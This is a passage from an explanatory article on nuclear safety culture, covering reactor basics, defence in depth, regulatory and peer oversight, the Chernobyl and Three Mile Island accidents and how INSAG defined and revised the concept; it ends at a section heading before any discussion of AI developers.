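# Safety culture in the nuclear industry and what proposals for AI developers have taken from it

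## How nuclear plants are run and who oversees them

Safety culture is the shared values and behaviours that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when safety competes with other goals. The term comes from the nuclear power industry, which adopted it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine. Operators and regulators have since tried to define, inspect for and score safety culture, and some writers now propose that companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from this work. To follow the nuclear cases, readers need some idea of what a reactor does, how it can fail and who is responsible for preventing failure.

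### The reactor and its barriers

A nuclear power plant uses heat from splitting atoms to make steam, which spins a turbine that generates electricity. Inside the reactor, neutrons split atoms of the fuel, usually uranium. Each split, or fission, releases heat and more neutrons, which split further atoms. In the most common designs, the fuel sits in long metal rods under water. The Utah Office of Energy Development's *How Does a Reactor Work?* (2026) explains that the water carries heat away and slows the neutrons down, which makes them better at splitting uranium. Operators control the rate of the reaction by sliding control rods, which absorb neutrons, into or out of the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel.

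Pushing the control rods in all at once stops the reaction. Either an operator or an automatic system can start this emergency shutdown, called a scram or reactor trip, according to *Scram*, a glossary entry by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants. In a pressurised water reactor, the most widespread type, the rods usually drop into place within two to four seconds, according to the reference article *SCRAM*.

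After a scram stops fission, the reactor keeps producing heat, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. Operators cannot stop this decay. According to the Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown. That may fall to about 20 within an hour and about 10 within a day, but the decline is much slower from then on, and the heat remains significant for weeks and even months. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) points out that one per cent of a large plant's full power is still 30 million watts.

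Operators have to keep cooling the fuel after a reactor shuts down, and in most plants that takes electric pumps. A plant that has just shut down no longer makes its own electricity, so it draws on the grid or, if the grid has failed, on emergency diesel generators. Without cooling, the fuel heats up until it melts and may release radioactive material, as Touran notes happened at Fukushima in Japan. Spent fuel that workers have already taken out of the reactor also needs cooling.

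The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Containment Barriers* describes three physical barriers between the fuel and the public. The innermost is the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel pellets. If it is damaged, radioactive material can get into the cooling water. The second barrier is the reactor coolant system, the vessel and pipes that hold that water, and the third is the containment building, which surrounds the other two. A long loss of cooling threatens all three, because overheated fuel bursts its cladding and the steam and gas that follow put pressure on the two outer barriers.

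The general strategy, which engineers call defence in depth, is to put several independent levels of protection in the way of an accident, so that if one fails the next is still there. Wellock's *Defense in depth* dates its use for civilian reactors to a 1965 letter to Congress from Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the American authority at the time. Besides walls, the levels include access controls, duplicate safety systems and emergency response, according to the NRC's *Defense in depth*, which says that a plant should never rely on one layer alone, however robust.

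Defence in depth relies on layers of protection that fail independently of one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three layers fails once in every hundred times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. If one careless maintenance department looks after all three, the failures are no longer independent, and the real figure could be closer to one in a hundred. *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes as the basis of its safety standards, lists management and a strong safety culture among the things that provide defence in depth, alongside good design and sound operating procedures, because the people who run a plant can weaken every other layer at once.

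### Who is responsible for what

The company that holds the licence to operate a plant, the licensee, has the main responsibility for its safety. Under the IAEA principles, the licensee keeps that responsibility for the lifetime of the plant and cannot delegate it to designers, contractors or anyone else. Each country also needs a regulator with legal authority, technical competence and enough independence to resist pressure from interested parties. Before the plant can start up, the licensee must satisfy the regulator that its safety measures are adequate. After that, the regulator inspects the plant and can stop operations, but does not run it.

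The IAEA, a United Nations-linked body in Vienna, writes safety standards and sends review teams, but each state regulates its own plants and decides whether to adopt the standards for them. The standards are binding on the agency itself and on states in operations that the agency assists.

Nuclear operators also have a reason to watch each other, since an accident at one plant damages the prospects of all the others. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to evaluate one another's plants, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work internationally. In the IAEA's 2017 report *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, INSAG, the expert group that advises the agency on nuclear safety, described three separate systems of oversight. The industry's system has four layers: the licensee with its own internal checks,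 the other operators in the country, international reviews by industry peers, and reviews by outside bodies such as the IAEA. The regulator forms the second system. The public, the press and parliament form the third, and can press for change when both the industry and the regulator fall short. INSAG also acknowledged that peer reviewers may keep part of their work confidential so that people will speak candidly, and that outsiders may then doubt that the review is truly independent.

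INSAG wants the licensee to have its own safety oversight group that is outside the chain of command for running the plant and reports separately to the chief executive. It also wants a committee that includes independent nuclear experts, and a board that challenges the executives on safety even if its members cannot follow every technical detail.

### Schedule and caution

A nuclear plant is expensive to build but comparatively cheap to fuel, so most of its costs continue during a shutdown, while its income stops. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a plant supplying 1,000 megawatts sells about $960,000 worth of electricity a day. Some inspections and repairs require shutting down the reactor, so a manager who wants to examine a suspicious pipe more closely may have to give up several days of sales. During a planned shutdown for refuelling, workers have to fit hundreds of jobs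 into a few weeks, and each extra check can delay the restart.

Waiting for a safety check has a certain and immediate cost, which is recorded in the accounts under somebody's name. The wait usually prevents no accident, because none would have happened anyway. A manager who skips a check will therefore almost always get away with it, and may come to believe that the check was never needed.

Official principles do not remove the conflict between safety and other demands. The IAEA requires management to ensure that other demands do not compromise safety. But it also asks for the highest level of safety "that can reasonably be achieved" without unduly limiting the use of the plant, and someone has to judge what is reasonable. INSAG says more bluntly that a board must put its responsibility for nuclear safety before profits and share value, and must be seen to do so. The IAEA report adds in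 a footnote that directors also have a duty to protect the shareholders' investment, which gives them another reason to prevent accidents. That is surely right over the life of a plant, since a core meltdown would destroy the investment. It is less helpful when managers are deciding whether to postpone a single repair, because the chance that the delay will cause an accident is tiny, while the cost of missing the restart date is known exactly.

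The NRC treats pressure to meet production goals as a normal part of work. Its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests training managers to recognise when operational or maintenance goals are making them less receptive to safety concerns. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), an NRC inspection procedure in force since September 2026, suggests that inspectors ask staff how management reacts when a safety concern upsets the schedule and the plant misses a production goal.

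### A leak, from report to closure

Nuclear plants have standing systems for catching problems before they grow. The main one is the corrective action program, in which a plant records problems, ranks them, finds their causes and tracks repairs. For example, if a mechanic walking past a backup cooling pump sees water dripping from a valve, she files a report in the program. Because the pump has a safety function, control room operators are also told right away, and they judge whether the pump could still do its job.

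Next, a screening group ranks the report. The ranking should depend on the possible consequences, so a drip on a backup cooling pump goes ahead of a much larger leak in a washroom. An engineer then looks for the cause, finds a seal made of the wrong material, and checks whether other valves have the same seal. Maintenance crews replace the seals. If planners postpone the job, someone has to assess the delay and decide what to do about the leak in the meantime. For a serious problem, staff return later to check that the repair worked. Someone tells the mechanic what was done about her report, and the plant closes it. A year later, an analyst comparing old reports may notice that this was the fourth bad seal from one supplier, a pattern that can't be seen in any single report.

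A federal rule known as Criterion XVI requires American plants to promptly identify and correct faults of every kind. When a fault is significant, the plant must also find the cause, keep the fault from recurring and report it to the appropriate levels of management (quoted in NRC, 2009).

Schedule pressure can affect any of these steps. The mechanic may decide the form is not worth her time, the screeners may rank the leak too low, or the engineer may declare the valve acceptable as it stands. One such decision can be sound, but a long run of them is more concerning. The NRC procedure lists "use-as-is" decisions, loosened acceptance criteria and repeated work orders as possible signs that a plant has come to accept degraded equipment.

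Suppose the mechanic's supervisor tells her not to enter the leak in the system until the plant has restarted. She can go to the employee concerns program, a channel outside the line of management. NRC guidance recommends such a program for organisations large enough to support one, but does not require it. Under the guidance, workers might walk in, telephone a hotline or use a drop box. The office should be easy to reach, but not so visible that everyone sees who visits. Staff there should protect her identity and still find a way to give her an answer, and her concern should get the same technical review as any other report. She can also go directly to the NRC, whose regulations forbid her employer to retaliate.

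### What "safety culture" names

A plant can have both programs, fully documented, and get little from either. The research reactor at the NIST Center for Neutron Research in Maryland had a corrective action program before an accident damaged its fuel in February 2021. *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation* (Gahan, 2023) recounts that the program was later judged ineffective and poorly implemented, and that the regulator ordered a new one. Redrafting the program could not fix the attitude of the workforce, who had learned from the old one to see the whole thing as "at best, a paperwork exercise".

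"Safety culture" refers to beliefs like this one and the behaviour that goes with them. Engineers can test a pump and auditors can check a procedure against the rules, but culture shows only in what people do, especially when goals conflict. Examples are whether a mechanic reports a leak the night before a restart, how her supervisor responds, and whether colleagues who watched what happened report the next leak. Culture belongs to a group more than to any one member, and managers cannot buy or install it, although their conduct shapes it every day. Equipment and procedures depend on it, since people have to maintain the pumps properly and follow the rules on reporting. INSAG calls workers the first line of defence because they are often the first to notice that something is wrong.

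No one can measure safety culture directly, so anyone judging it has to rely on indicators. A lagging indicator records a failure after it has happened, such as a release of radiation or a pump that did not start. A leading indicator is meant to change while there is still time to prevent a failure. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on what one is trying to foresee. An unplanned scram (a rapid reactor shutdown) is a lagging indicator of the poor maintenance that caused it, but it may also be a leading indicator of an accident with the same cause. Severe accidents are so rare that a badly run plant can go for decades without one, which makes a clean record weak evidence that a plant is well run.

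The NRC guidance suggests several possible early signs of trouble. A growing backlog of old, unresolved concerns points to a plant that does not fix the problems it finds. If workers raise a growing share of concerns anonymously, or take more of them to the NRC and fewer to their managers, they may be afraid to speak openly. But the link between these signs and later trouble is partly an assumption. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2011), an earlier version of the inspection procedure, called it a "key premise" of American oversight that weaknesses in finding and fixing problems will lead to performance issues that inspections or performance measures then detect. This helps only if the issues appear in time and inspectors are looking in the right place.

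The numbers can also be ambiguous. When a plant logs more problems than it did last year, its equipment may be getting worse or its workers may have become more willing to report problems. The NRC accepts that no single indicator is enough and that no absolute measurement identifies an unhealthy workplace. Under its 2026 procedure, inspectors should be wary when a department reports no problems of its own, because its threshold for reporting may be too high.

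## Chernobyl and the first definition of safety culture

The term "safety culture" dates from September 1986, when INSAG, the IAEA's expert advisory group, was drawing lessons from the Chernobyl accident four months earlier. INSAG based its first account of the accident, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, on what Soviet scientists had told a meeting in Vienna. Later Soviet inquiries contradicted parts of that testimony, and INSAG corrected its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. By then the term had spread through the industry, although some of the rule-breaking that first prompted it had never happened.

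### The reactor

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet design that produced 3,200 megawatts of heat at full power. In the most common reactors, water slows the neutrons, so boiling it away weakens the reaction. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and the water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. When more of the water turns to steam, more neutrons remain to split atoms, which makes more heat and more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles voids and the strength of this effect the void coefficient, which was strongly positive on the night of the accident.

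At high power, the fuel counteracted the steam effect, because fuel absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter. Below about 20 per cent of full power, according to INSAG-1, the steam effect was stronger, so a small rise in power would tend to cause a further rise.

How far such a rise can go depends on a small fraction of the neutrons, written β, that emerge seconds after fission instead of at once. The delay gives control systems time to react. Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from balance. Once it exceeds β, the immediate neutrons alone make the reaction grow, far too fast for control rods to stop it. INSAG-7 reported that losing all cooling water from an RBMK with well-used fuel would raise reactivity by four to five times β. The designers had calculated that reactivity would peak at about twice β and then turn negative, so that the reactor would shut itself down.

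The control rods were also flawed. They took 18 seconds to travel all the way into the core, several times as long as in a pressurised water reactor. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorber arrived. INSAG calls this a "positive scram", an emergency shutdown that begins by adding reactivity.

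It was therefore dangerous to have too many rods fully out at once. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorbing power still in the core as a number of equivalent rods. In 1986 INSAG gave the minimum as 30 rods, but INSAG-7 gives it as 15 at the time of the accident. The Soviets raised it to 30 afterwards. Operators thought of the margin as a tool for spreading power evenly through a core 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. They did not know that a low margin also strengthened the steam effect. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result.

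### The night of the test

The test at Chernobyl was meant to show that a turbine could run the cooling pumps during a power failure until the emergency diesel generators started. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after losing its steam, and engineers hoped to draw 40 to 50 seconds of useful electricity from it. Unit 4 should have passed this test before it entered service in December 1983. The voltage had dropped too fast in earlier attempts. Electrical specialists led the new attempt, and the staff treated it as an electrical job with no bearing on reactor safety.

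At 01:06 on 25 April 1986 the operators began to lower the power, with a margin of 31 rods. They reached half power, 1,600 megawatts of heat, before 04:00. By 07:10 the margin had fallen to 13.2 rods, below the minimum, though it later recovered. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required, so that it would not start by mistake. Then the controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours with its emergency cooling still disconnected.

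The operators resumed the power reduction at 23:10, aiming for 700 to 1,000 megawatts. At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 megawatts, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power fell to 30 megawatts. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, then built up in the core and slowed the reaction. To compensate, the operators pulled out more control rods. By 01:03 they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, well short of the planned level, and they decided to run the test there.

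By then the operators had also blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. INSAG understood in 1986 that the operators wanted to keep the reactor running in case they had to repeat the test. They started a seventh and an eighth cooling pump, and the heavy flow left little steam in the core. The water entering it was only about 3°C below boiling, so a slight rise in power could fill the lower core with steam. At 01:22:30 the plant computer saved readings from which engineers later calculated that the margin was 8 rods.

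At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine. The turbine slowed, and the four pumps it was powering slowed with it. A Soviet commission's 1991 report, reprinted in INSAG-7, found that nothing happened over roughly the next half minute that called for intervention. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

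Almost all the control rods started down from the top together. Later calculations suggest that, at a margin of 7 rods, the emergency system would have added reactivity for its first eight seconds. Within three seconds the power passed 530 megawatts, and Soviet experts calculated that a second later it reached a hundred times full power. Fuel broke into fragments, the water around it flashed to steam and the pressure tubes burst. The chamber around the core could withstand steam from two broken tubes, but more than two had burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate, which tore the remaining tubes apart and jammed the rods halfway. A second explosion two or three seconds later threw fuel and graphite out of the building.

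Two workers died in the explosion, and 28 more people died of acute radiation syndrome within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The authorities evacuated 135,000 people from the surrounding area.

### The verdict of 1986

The Soviet delegation told the Vienna meeting in August 1986 that the prime cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the unit's staff. INSAG then had one week to write its report, INSAG-1. It warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct, but accepted the main points of the Soviet account. It named errors and violations of procedure as the major factors, and described a "series of wilful violations of procedure, extraordinary as they were", which had combined with the reactor's characteristics at low power to cause the disaster.

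INSAG criticised the design, saying that automatic systems must act as soon as a plant is seriously threatened and that Chernobyl's shutdown system had not met this requirement. But nobody had told the group about the rods that added reactivity, and it placed the root cause in what it called the "human element".

The new term appeared in a heading about the need for a "safety culture" in all operating plants. Under it, INSAG called for better training, audits to prevent complacency, and a permanent awareness among staff that any departure from procedure could affect safety. It wanted one senior member of the operating staff to have full authority over the safety of the plant. It added that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture", which it described as a "reinforcement process" to go with the necessary disciplinary measures. INSAG did not define the term, but the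 context suggests that in 1986 safety culture was mainly something control room staff should have had, and that its chief sign was respect for procedures.

### What INSAG corrected

The IAEA published the correction in November 1992. INSAG now went back over the individual charges against the operators, and several of them collapsed.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed; INSAG had relied on oral statements by Soviet experts |
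| They ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade this, though the flow through several pumps apparently exceeded the limits |
| They disconnected the emergency core cooling | The rules allowed it with the chief engineer's approval, which they had, but 11 hours was far longer than necessary |
| They blocked the shutdown signal linked to the turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
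| They disabled the shutdown signal for water level in the steam drums | They did not, and the rules would have allowed it |
| They let the rod margin fall below its minimum | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised in 1986 |

INSAG wrote in 1986 that the blocked turbine signal would have saved the reactor. In 1992 it thought the signal might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, since it would have sent the same faulty rods into the same core. INSAG also wrote in 1986 that an operator had read a printout clearly warning of the low margin and started the test anyway. According to the Soviet commission, nobody in the control room had the figure for the margin. Staff at the Smolensk plant calculated it after the accident from Chernobyl's magnetic tape.

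The new evidence also showed how much others had known. In late 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania discovered that the rods could add reactivity, and the commission reported that tests at Chernobyl Unit 4 showed the same effect. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but made none. The institute that acted as scientific manager of the design warned that a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". An accident at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had also pointed to weaknesses, but officials blamed a manufacturing defect, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned the real causes.

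The design had broken Soviet rules from the start. Designers had to list every departure from the safety regulations and get the regulator's approval for it. The designers of Unit 4 listed none, so nobody worked out how to compensate for the departures, and three state committees approved the safety report in 1975. One of them, the committee that supervised nuclear safety, belonged until 1984 to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. INSAG concluded that the Soviet Union had no regulator strong and independent enough to withstand pressure for production. In a foreword, the IAEA's director general added that the country had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

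INSAG still thought that the operators' critical actions were badly judged, and it criticized most harshly their decision to go ahead with the test at 200 megawatts. It wrote that when the staff could not reach the planned power, they "did not stop and think" but changed the test on the spot. That criticism is sound even though the 700-megawatt rule did not exist, because the operators' own test plan specified a higher power and they had no analysis showing that a lower one was safe.

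The exact trigger remains uncertain. The Soviet commission held that pressing the shutdown button started the accident. INSAG, more cautiously, thought that steam from the slowing pumps had probably added some reactivity and that the rods were probably decisive. It thought the exact order hardly mattered, since either flaw could have destroyed the reactor. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, did not accept even the revised version. He had been there during the accident, and he had an obvious interest in the answer, since a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in prison. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, an article for the trade magazine NEI, Dyatlov (1995) disputed, among other things, that the heavy pump flow had brought the incoming water closer to boiling.

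### Does the concept survive?

In 1992 INSAG again attributed the accident to a deficient safety culture, but now in the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear plants as well as at Chernobyl itself. The revised facts arguably fit the term better than the original ones did. Operators who break rules may be careless, badly trained or under orders, but the design organisation gave a safety problem far too little weight when it learned that its emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction, promised a repair and then let the matter drop for more than two years.

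But if INSAG could keep its diagnosis after the evidence had changed so much, the diagnosis may be too easy to make. In 1986 INSAG took the long disconnection of the emergency cooling as a sign of how the staff regarded violations. By 1992 it knew that the rules had allowed the disconnection and believed that it had played no part in starting the accident, but still called it evidence of a poor safety culture. This can be defended, because running a reactor for 11 hours without a vital safety system is careless whether or not a rule forbids it. Still, INSAG had reached the same conclusion for a different reason, and it never said what evidence would have led it to find the culture sound.

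INSAG also had no comparison between Chernobyl and other Soviet plants. It assumed that Chernobyl's practices were typical. A Soviet psychological laboratory had studied the plant's personnel before and after the accident, and the commission described them as "no better, but no worse" than those elsewhere. If Chernobyl was typical, poor culture could explain why the Soviet industry was likely to have a serious accident sooner or later, but not why it happened at this reactor on this night. Explaining that requires the reactor's low power, the xenon in its core, the withdrawn control rods and the flaw in the rods' design.

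The choice of explanation also affects the remedy. If the operators are at fault, the natural response is training and discipline. The Soviet authorities, whatever they told the Vienna meeting, began changing the hardware. Less than six weeks after the accident, they announced plans to add fixed absorbers to the cores of their other RBMKs, raise the minimum margin and limit how far operators could withdraw the rods. The commission took the speed of this announcement as evidence that the designers had already known what was wrong. The authorities later shortened the rods' travel time from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate fast shutdown system that acts in under 2.5 seconds. Unlike safety culture, these changes protect a reactor even when its operators are careless.

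INSAG had accepted the Soviet account as plausible without trying to construct alternatives. It had little time and no access to the rule books, but it also had not questioned its main witnesses very hard, although it would soon ask every nuclear worker to have a questioning attitude.

### The definition of 1991

INSAG developed the concept in two more reports before it corrected its account of the accident. The first, *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-3, 1988), made safety culture a basic management principle. As quoted in the second, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991), the 1988 report tied the term to the "personal dedication and accountability of all individuals" whose work affects plant safety. It also described "an all pervading safety thinking" that was supposed to produce a questioning attitude, guard against complacency and encourage organisations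 to regulate themselves.

Readers wanted to know how to tell whether a plant had a safety culture. INSAG-4 acknowledged that there was no consensus on what the term meant and proposed a definition that the industry still uses.

INSAG's definition begins with an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes". Characteristics include structures, such as reporting lines and budgets, so the culture is more than a state of mind. The assembly must exist "in organizations and individuals", so a conscientious operator in a negligent company does not amount to a safety culture, and neither does a company with excellent policies that its staff ignore. It must also produce a result, because it "establishes that" safety issues get attention, both "as an overriding priority" and to the degree "warranted by their significance". The definition covers only "nuclear plant safety" issues, which leaves out ordinary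 workplace accidents.

INSAG divided safety culture into two components: the framework of policies, responsibilities and resources that management builds, and the way staff at all levels respond to that framework and benefit from it. This division shifts much of the responsibility for safety away from the operators, where INSAG had placed it in 1986. Operators cannot be expected to respond well to a framework in which the dangers of their reactor are hidden from them.

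INSAG's demands start with governments, which must pass adequate laws and fund and support regulators properly. A company that runs a plant should publish a safety policy, make clear who is accountable and provide enough experienced people that nobody has to rush. INSAG also asked for an internal safety unit and for reviews by outsiders, as it did again in 2017.

Managers have to turn policy into daily work by defining each person's duties, checking that staff are competent and making sure they follow procedures. INSAG wanted training to explain why a task matters and what a mistake could lead to. The Chernobyl operators had never learned why the rod margin mattered or what could happen if they got it wrong. Managers should not base bonuses on output alone. They should treat errors mostly as something to learn from and discipline people only for gross negligence or repeated failings, taking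 care not to punish staff in ways that lead them to hide mistakes.

INSAG asked individuals for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before starting a job, a worker should ask what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and whether anything is unusual. If a problem comes up, the worker should stop and think. This advice applies to the moment at Chernobyl when the operators could not raise the reactor's power above 200 megawatts.

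### Looking for evidence

INSAG assumed that qualities such as dedication and a questioning attitude "lead naturally to tangible manifestations", and that an assessor could work back from those to the culture underneath. It also expected every organisation to read its general principles and reply, "But this is what we do already". To make that reply harder, it added an appendix of 143 numbered entries, many of them containing several questions. Among other things, INSAG suggested asking:

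- how often production needs interfere with scheduled training;
- whether anyone can name a case in which attitude to safety decided a promotion;
- what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake;
- whether managers use a delayed restart to show staff that safety comes first;
- whether the regulator's budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry;
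- where researchers can appeal if nobody acts on their warning that an earlier safety analysis may be wrong.

The better questions require an example or a record. Any manager can claim that safety counts in promotions, but it is harder to invent a candidate who was passed over on safety grounds. The question about appeals would have been worth asking the Soviet industry in 1984, when a flaw in the control rods had been reported and then forgotten.

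The balance of the list is less convincing. Of the 143 entries, 105 concern the company operating the plant, 14 the regulator and only 8 the organisations that design reactors. A year later, INSAG gave design defects a leading place in its explanation of Chernobyl. An assessor using the whole list at Chernobyl in 1985 would have spent most of the time with the operating company's staff, who knew least about the control rods.

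INSAG wanted the questions to provoke thought rather than serve as a checklist with yes or no answers, and it gave no scores, weights or pass mark. This makes it harder for a plant to prepare the right answers in advance. But two assessors could also hear the same replies to the same questions and reach opposite conclusions, and INSAG-4 gives no way to decide between them.

### Testing the definition

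By this definition, a plant's safety culture can fail without an accident. A plant that leaves its emergency cooling disconnected for longer than necessary has given a safety issue too little attention, even if nobody ever needs the cooling. This makes the concept potentially useful to inspectors, who cannot wait for accidents. An accident also does not prove that the culture was poor, since people may have given the danger the attention it deserved and been unlucky. Following rules is not enough to meet the definition. At Chernobyl, procedures required the operators to block the turbine signal, so strictly obedient operators would have blocked it too.

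INSAG did not spell out how to judge an issue's "significance". The low rod margin was enormously significant, but the operators did not know how significant, and they probably did not know its value during the critical part of the test. If an assessor judges significance with hindsight, the operators failed, but so will almost anyone who has an accident, because accidents reveal which issues mattered. If the assessor goes by what people knew at the time, ignorance becomes an excuse, and an organisation can protect its reputation by not investigating. A fair standard would be what people knew or could reasonably have found out. Under that standard, the designers would be at fault because they had the test results from 1983, and the night shift would be less to blame.

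The definition also contains two standards of priority that can conflict. "Overriding" suggests that safety always wins, while "warranted" suggests that the response should be proportionate to the problem. Elsewhere, INSAG-4 says that safety has "the utmost priority", overriding production "if necessary", and later that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives". A manager with a minor leak and a restart due in the morning could use one phrase to justify waiting and another to justify going ahead. Presumably INSAG meant that serious safety issues override everything and trivial ones do not, but that does not settle the hard decisions, where people disagree about how serious the issue is.

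The definition also has a logical problem, because INSAG defined safety culture by its result, as whatever characteristics and attitudes ensure that safety gets proper attention. By that definition a plant either has a safety culture or lacks one, and a "bad safety culture" is a contradiction in terms. INSAG-7 accordingly refers to Chernobyl's "lack of safety culture", though it also uses phrases such as "poor level of safety culture", which treat it as a matter of degree. The definition also makes it impossible to test whether safety culture leads people to pay attention to safety, because this is true by definition. A researcher would have to measure the attitudes and structures separately and then see whether better attention, or fewer failures, followed.

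### The 1998 report

Seven years after INSAG-4, the IAEA published *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), a report on practical application. The report conceded that although the definition was widely known, its practical applications "have not been adequately summarized or widely disseminated". It repeated the definition unchanged and tried to make it more concrete.

The IAEA now said that the characteristics and attitudes should be "commonly held", meaning that a majority acknowledges a core of key values, and "relatively stable", meaning that they change gradually. This helps to distinguish a culture from a passing mood or the views of one good manager. The IAEA also described safety culture as a mixture of values, standards, morals and norms of acceptable behaviour, and extended it from nuclear hazards to ordinary and personal safety. It was more realistic about priorities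 than the 1991 definition had been. It said that the significance of safety issues would vary between organisations and that each would have to decide which issues came first with the resources it had, but not how to settle disagreements about the order.

The agency declined to give a formula for improving a culture. Some countries had relied on behavioural science and others on quality management, and it recommended a balance of both. It also described three stages of development. At the lowest, an organisation bases safety solely on rules and regulations and sees it as an outside demand. At the next, good safety performance becomes one of the organisation's own goals, and at the highest, its people believe that performance can always improve. INSAG's main complaint in 1986 had been that operators broke the rules, but by 1998 an organisation that only followed the rules was at the lowest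 stage.

The stages help managers discuss where their organisation is and where they want it to be, but they are a poor way to measure safety culture. The IAEA accepted that an organisation could show any combination of characteristics from all three stages at once, so a plant with a mixed record has no definite place on the scale. The report also suggested that investing in safety culture could benefit plants built to earlier standards, as a further layer of defence in depth. Good staff can make an old plant safer, but the RBMK was an old design that relied on operators for some of the protection that should have been built into the reactor. INSAG had complained in 1992 that this made it "unduly reliant on sound operator action".

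## INPO and the oversight of plants by their peers

American utilities founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They had been evaluating one another's plants for several years when INSAG first used the term "safety culture". INPO has no legal powers. It works because each utility has reason to fear an accident at another's plant, and only to the extent that chief executives will act on criticism the public does not see.

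### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which draw heat out of the reactor's cooling water. This caused the turbine and then the reactor to shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor coolant system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but stuck open when it should have closed. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, instruments in the control room showed the valve as closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping through it as steam.

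The reactor had no gauge to show whether water covered the core. Operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and assumed that a high enough level there meant the core was covered too. As the pressure fell, the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the operators switched them off. Emergency pumps were adding water, but the operators cut back the flow because it might fill the pressurizer completely. The core lost its water, overheated and partly melted.

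Little radiation escaped. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. But the reactor never ran again, and public distrust of nuclear power grew.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Witnesses kept using the word "mindset". The Kemeny Commission's *Attitudes and Practices* recounts that Roger Mattson, an NRC safety director, used it five times within ten minutes at a public hearing. Regulators had concentrated on equipment and assumed that an operator could only improve matters, so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious. After years without any known harm to the public, people in the industry had also become convinced that their plants were safe enough. The commission looked beyond the operators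 to the people who decided what operators should know and what their instruments should show them, whereas INSAG, seven years later, at first blamed Chernobyl mainly on its operators.

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* recommended strict government standards but warned that meeting them would not guarantee safety. It said the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence", with independent evaluations and a system for collecting and sharing operating experience from every plant. Each company should have a separate safety group reporting to senior management. The report suggested that the recently created INPO might run the evaluations.

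### Why utilities police each other

The utilities had begun to act before the commission gave its advice. One of INPO's founders later told the NRC that by April and May of 1979 many people in the industry had seen that they "had best establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety".

The utilities had two reasons to care about each other's plants. The first was that the public and politicians tend to judge nuclear power as a whole. The journalist Francisco Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, points to the Fukushima accident in Japan, which halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and led Germany to close its plants. The second was money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, the owners of other large reactors must contribute when the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. Jack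 Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were in effect insuring one another.

An invented example shows why this leads to mutual policing. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 50 utilities $1 billion. A utility that lowers its chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves itself $1 million on average, but it saves the other 49 utilities $49 million. Left alone, it will probably spend too little on safety. The others have a strong interest in making it spend more, but each would prefer to leave the trouble and expense to somebody else.

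The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), described how the American industry overcame this problem. He called the result "communitarian regulation", in which the members of an industry develop a shared morality and hold one another to it. Rees judged it a surprising success.

### From the visit to the rating

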